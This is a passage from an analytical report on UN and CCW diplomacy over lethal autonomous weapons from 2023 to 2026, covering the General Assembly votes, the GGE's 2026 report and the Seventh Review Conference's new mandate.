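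The third argument concerns subject matter. Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the First Committee that a discussion in the Assembly could cover ethics, human rights law, international criminal law, the UN Charter and uses outside armed conflict. Ethics is the least convincing item, because the GGE has discussed it for years. Policing, a use outside armed conflict, is the most convincing, because human rights law governs it in peacetime and the CCW does not. Iran said it supported human rights in principle but thought them out of place in a First Committee resolution, and Russia complained of "undue focus" on them. Neither country named a better forum for discussing police use.

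### The replies

India called parallel mandates "a duplication of efforts and resources", and Russia saw no "added value" in repeating in New York what experts had discussed in Geneva for years. The objection has some merit, since much of the May meeting's audience already knew the subject from the GGE, and small foreign ministries have few people to send to either city. Pakistan suggested that the CCW negotiate a protocol on the weapons while other UN bodies took up military uses of AI more broadly. That would reduce the overlap, but neither track would cover the use of autonomous weapons in policing.

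A second worry is that two forums might produce conflicting rules. The resolutions use "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in their title but mostly "autonomous weapons systems" in their text. China objected that these are different concepts, Israel said that dropping "lethal" would widen the debate and slow it down, and Russia said the inconsistency could create "legal uncertainty". There is no conflict yet, because the resolutions contain no rules for weapons. The difference would matter if negotiators in New York and Geneva settled on different definitions, because a government could then accept whichever treaty did not restrict its own weapons.

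The reply about expertise is the hardest to dismiss, because writing a rule on how weapons select targets requires people who understand the technology. The United States repeated its 2020 argument about the specialists who attend the CCW, and Poland said that other forums often lack such capacity. But governments could send the same officers and lawyers to New York if the talks there became serious. Two days of informal consultations gave them little reason to do so. The GGE also hasn't lacked expertise. The United States counted more than fifteen substantive proposals from delegations in the two years to November 2023, but delegations had not agreed on the legal form of any result.

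### What a resolution can do

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that do not bind states, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. The 164 governments that voted for the 2025 text therefore took on no legal duty about autonomous weapons. But the Assembly can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, set its timetable and decide whether it makes decisions by vote. Any resulting treaty binds only the states that join it.

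It has done this for other weapons. In December 2016 the Assembly called a conference to ban nuclear weapons, and negotiators adopted the text the following July. By October 2025, 95 states had signed that treaty and 74 had become parties, none of which had nuclear weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports, at a 2013 conference that required consensus. Its supporters then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. Voting in the Assembly can get around a veto, but it cannot make the outvoted states join. It can also cause lasting resentment. Ten years later, Cuba was still abstaining on the annual resolution about the Arms Trade Treaty and complaining of a "premature vote".

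By the end of 2025, the Assembly had not called such a conference for autonomous weapons. It may well have had the votes to do so, but the sponsors chose to propose texts that nearly every state could support. This kept the backing of Japan, South Korea and Australia and preserved the CCW as the central forum.

### The CCW's own track

The CCW talks in Geneva had meanwhile made a little progress. In November 2023, between the committee's vote on the first resolution and the plenary's, the CCW's parties gave the GGE a new mandate to draw up, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The 2021 mandate had referred only to "possible measures". "Elements of an instrument" implies a document, though the parties left open whether it would be a protocol, a political declaration or something weaker. The timing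 suggests that the prospect of a rival forum helped bring about the new mandate. Several governments that disliked the idea of such a forum, including the United States and Australia, had used their explanations of vote that same month to ask for a strong mandate.

The GGE's chair collected the elements in a "rolling text", a draft that he revised during the discussions. At the Group's session in September 2025, 42 states, about a third of the CCW's parties, declared in a joint statement that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations in the CCW and that they were ready to begin. Human Rights Watch had counted 40 supporters of new law in 2021, so the number had barely grown, but these states made a firmer commitment by accepting a particular draft as the starting point. The Group could not open negotiations itself because its mandate covered only the drafting of elements.

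## The Geneva talks and the General Assembly vote of 2026

The GGE had two weeks of meetings in 2026, one in March and one from 31 August to 4 September, to finish its elements before its mandate ran out. When the March session opened, over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. By the end of that week, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a group of African states and others had joined them, bringing the number to over 70. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among these states, just over half of the Convention's 128. In March Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the GGE's chair, In den Bosch, thought that states would realistically miss Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty, and that their trouble agreeing even on non-binding elements showed how hard progress was.

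### The text of 4 September

The GGE officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September, but delegations finished early on Saturday. In den Bosch had stopped the clock, which lets diplomats overrun a deadline without formally missing it. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported agreement by 128 countries, which is the number of CCW parties. Because the Group works by consensus, a party could be counted among the 128 without having said anything.

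The main novelty was a "working characterization" of LAWS, which falls short of a legal definition. The Group had never before agreed on such a characterization. According to the United Nations' unofficial, machine-made transcript of the session, In den Bosch read the Group's understanding of it into the record hours before the adoption. The characterization is based on what a system is capable of doing. The Group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. Under that wording, a government could keep a weapon out of the rules by describing its autonomous mode as secondary.

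In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which limits what the characterization covers. It refers to targets chosen by the people planning or carrying out an attack, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the system only a category, such as tanks, and the system determines which tanks to attack, it remains a LAWS. Colombia and Ireland later said that future work should take this reading into account. EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis of the report, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" The question has some force, because the chair had to supply a reading of the words before anyone adopted them.

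In den Bosch presented the rest of the report the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations' transcript of that day, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records his summary. The elements affirm that IHL applies to LAWS and set out related prohibitions and regulations. They require control and human judgment so that the use of LAWS complies with IHL, list measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and address responsibility and accountability. The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

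### What the Group left out

In August the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), had called the characterization in the July draft "workable and principled" and warned against weakening it. The Group agreed on a characterization but dropped other parts of the draft. According to Brazil, every earlier version of the rolling text had said that LAWS must be reliable and predictable and their use traceable, but the final report did not. Ireland regretted the loss of ethical perspectives and of legal reviews for systems modified after approval. Norway regretted the lack of a requirement that a human authorize material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. The ICRC regretted that the Group had not kept a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

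Governments explained these gaps differently. The United States said that the Group had needed more time, for example to settle when and how states should review modified systems. Austria said that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that those two countries watered down the report. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and plainly favours a treaty. But his account is compatible with the American one, since late and fundamental changes can leave a group short of time.

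Delegations also disagreed about whether what remained of the report followed the "two-tier approach", under which states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Spain, France and India said that it did, while Cuba said that it did not. The ICRC's assessment helps to explain how they could both be right. It found that the report has prohibitions but mostly recalls general rules of IHL, without turning them into specific guidance for those who develop and use the weapons. The report can therefore have two tiers without forbidding anything that was previously lawful. Türkiye joined the consensus on that understanding, stating that the word "must" in the text reflects obligations that a state already has, and that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

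The new text is loosely connected to the Guiding Principles. In the preparatory committee's debate on LAWS, only India mentioned the eleven principles, saying that the elements "build upon and concretize" them. This is a fair description of the principles on IHL, human responsibility, accountability and risk, but it fits principle (k) less well, because the subjects In den Bosch listed do not include the choice of forum. He argued for the forum himself, calling the consensus "evidence of the continuing value of that framework". The Group's recommendation also repeats the caveat that accompanied the principles in 2019, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

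### Agreement on the forum, disagreement on the law

The preparatory committee gave governments two days to react to the report. In their statements, governments addressed where states should work on LAWS and, separately, whether the result should bind them. The table includes Türkiye's statement to the GGE on 4 September.

| Speaker | Forum | Legal force and next step |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | CCW; other forums "counterproductive" | No new rules; further discussion |
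| Türkiye | CCW, by consensus | No binding instrument |
| India | CCW; no parallel mandates | Further deliberation and exchange of national practice |
| United States | CCW | Several more years of expert work; no stated view on binding force |
| Singapore | CCW | A binding treaty without the main military powers would be premature |
| South Africa | CCW; no transfer elsewhere | Negotiating mandate |
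| Norway, Switzerland | CCW | Negotiations on binding rules, with room for non-binding ones |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, ICRC | CCW | Negotiations on a binding protocol |
| Panama, Palestine | CCW, if necessary through Article 8 | Negotiations on a binding instrument |

No state at the meeting proposed to negotiate outside the CCW, and the governments that most wanted a treaty asked for it there. Brazil came closest to a warning when it said that the CCW offered the best path but that states could not postpone the goal indefinitely. So by September 2026 nearly everyone accepted the claim in principle (k), but it did not resolve their disagreements.

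The second half of the principle was just as popular. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), South Africa used almost the exact words of (k) on the opening day, praising the Convention for "balancing military necessity with humanitarian considerations". India spoke of the "fine balance" between the two. South Africa then asked for a negotiating mandate, while India asked for more deliberation. Russia again referred to "legitimate defense interests" instead of military necessity, and complained that some states and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to demand prohibitions.

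Supporters of negotiations argued mainly that the Group had formulated elements of an instrument, as the parties had asked in 2023, and that the next step was to negotiate the instrument itself. The ICRC said the Group's mandate had been fulfilled, and Norway added that negotiators could deal with the missing paragraphs. This is a reasonable argument about procedure, but it doesn't address Singapore's doubt that a treaty would be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out, or Russia's view that there was no convincing case for any new restriction.

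### The options paper and Article 8

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had submitted a working paper on the decisions open to the Review Conference. Belgium said the paper did not advocate any of them and left out options outside the CCW. The options ranged from renewing the existing mandate to a new protocol. Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand rejected renewal at once. France said it could support negotiations but would work towards any mandate that had consensus.

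Panama drew attention to a less familiar item in the paper, Article 8 of the Convention. Panama complained that some parties had turned consensus into a veto, and suggested that five days a year would be enough if the GGE was going to repeat the same discussions. Palestine wanted a conference on autonomous weapons under Article 8.2 if the Review Conference did not agree to negotiate.

An Article 8 conference needs the agreement of 65 parties, and 66 had already declared themselves ready to negotiate. In principle, the supporters of a treaty could have obtained their conference within the CCW despite Russia's objection. But it is doubtful that all 66 would have agreed to it. They had offered to negotiate on the basis of the elements, not to override the objection of a major military power, and only Panama and Palestine took up the idea in either debate. Such a conference would also have begun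 without agreement on whether it could adopt a protocol by vote.

### The October vote in New York

In October the First Committee approved a further resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). That was seven more than in the committee's 2025 vote and one fewer than in its 2023 vote. Support in New York had stayed almost level for four years, close to the most that any resolution can realistically get.

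Support for negotiating had grown much faster, but mostly during the March session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) still gave the figure as over 70 in September. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a different proposition, a legally binding instrument. A government can want binding rules in principle without accepting a particular draft as the place to start, and it can vote for a resolution without wanting either. The gap between 163 and 98 is only a rough measure of how much of the Assembly's majority would follow Austria and Brazil into a treaty, because the campaign counted declared positions and some governments had declared none.

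### The Review Conference opens without an agenda

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, Guterres urged it to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for a treaty. By then the conference was already in trouble over a question unrelated to autonomous weapons.

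For several years Russia had objected to observers who used CCW meetings to criticize it. It argued that chapter 10 of the rules of procedure, which covers campaign groups and regional organizations such as the European Union, gave these bodies no automatic right to speak in plenary. The dispute had already reduced the parties' 2025 annual meeting to 31 minutes, with no general debate, as Reaching Critical Will recorded. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia let observers speak on condition that they kept to their specialist subjects and accused no one, and it insisted that this set no precedent.

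In November, Russia blocked the opening session over the EU's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official interviewed in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Rauf did not blame Moscow alone. In his view, many delegations regard the EU as disruptive and hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine and says relatively little about Gaza. The parties spent the week in informal meetings.

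### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The main proposal before the conference was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed it early in the week and that a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. He bases his account of what followed partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings, but he also quotes the successive drafts.

By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. The alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the language of the 2023 mandate, and the alternative to "protocol" was "instrument or instruments". Under another passage, the future text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Løvold says hardly anyone knew what this meant, since the CCW is itself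 a framework with protocols attached.

During the night the supporters of a treaty made concessions on its legal form. The "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer committed the parties to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the draft contained neither term, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

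Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia in his headline, and says both weakened the text during the week. The objections he describes in the last hours are all Russian, however, and the summary in AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the softening to Russia's opposition. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, or it may have been a tactic to win more concessions. Either way it worked, because under the consensus rule the other delegations had to choose between Russia's wording and no mandate at all.

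### What the new mandate requires

In 2026 the parties asked the GGE to produce a complete instrument, a step beyond the 2023 mandate, which had asked only for elements of one. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, they left it to the GGE to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Any party can block that recommendation, and Løvold expects further delay at whichever later meeting has to adopt the result.

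The choice between "elaborate" and "negotiate" may matter less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on a Russian proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The more important difference is that the cybercrime committee was told to write a convention, while the GGE has been told to write "an instrument".

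Reports conflict on what else the conference adopted. Rauf says that it ended without formally adopting its agenda or rules of procedure, which kept it from its proper task of reviewing the Convention. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) says that it adopted a final declaration and approved cost estimates for 2027. But EconoTimes published that story on Friday afternoon, with a night of bargaining still to come, so it is weak evidence of how the conference ended. If the conference did not adopt an agenda, a party that came to regret the new mandate could challenge the conference's status, much as Russia denied that the GGE's session of September 2020 had any official status because of the way it met.

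### Reactions

Campaigners treated the result as a defeat. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement" and blamed the consensus principle. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome cast doubt on "the viability of the current negotiating framework", which directly challenges principle (k).

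Most of the governments that think the CCW has proved its worth had said so in September, citing the GGE's report, which was not binding. The United States said that the CCW had "just shown that it can deliver", Britain said that the report demonstrated the Convention's continuing relevance, and Israel called the report the latest example of why the CCW was the most appropriate forum. Pakistan set a harder test on the second day of the Review Conference, when it said that the decision on LAWS would make or break the Convention's credibility.

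Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will now have to pursue legal rules "elsewhere", but he names no government that has offered to host the talks. Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave if the CCW remains blocked. He expects their choice to depend on whether the work of 2027 and 2028 produces anything, and on whether enough of them have the political will to start a process like the Oslo process that banned cluster munitions.
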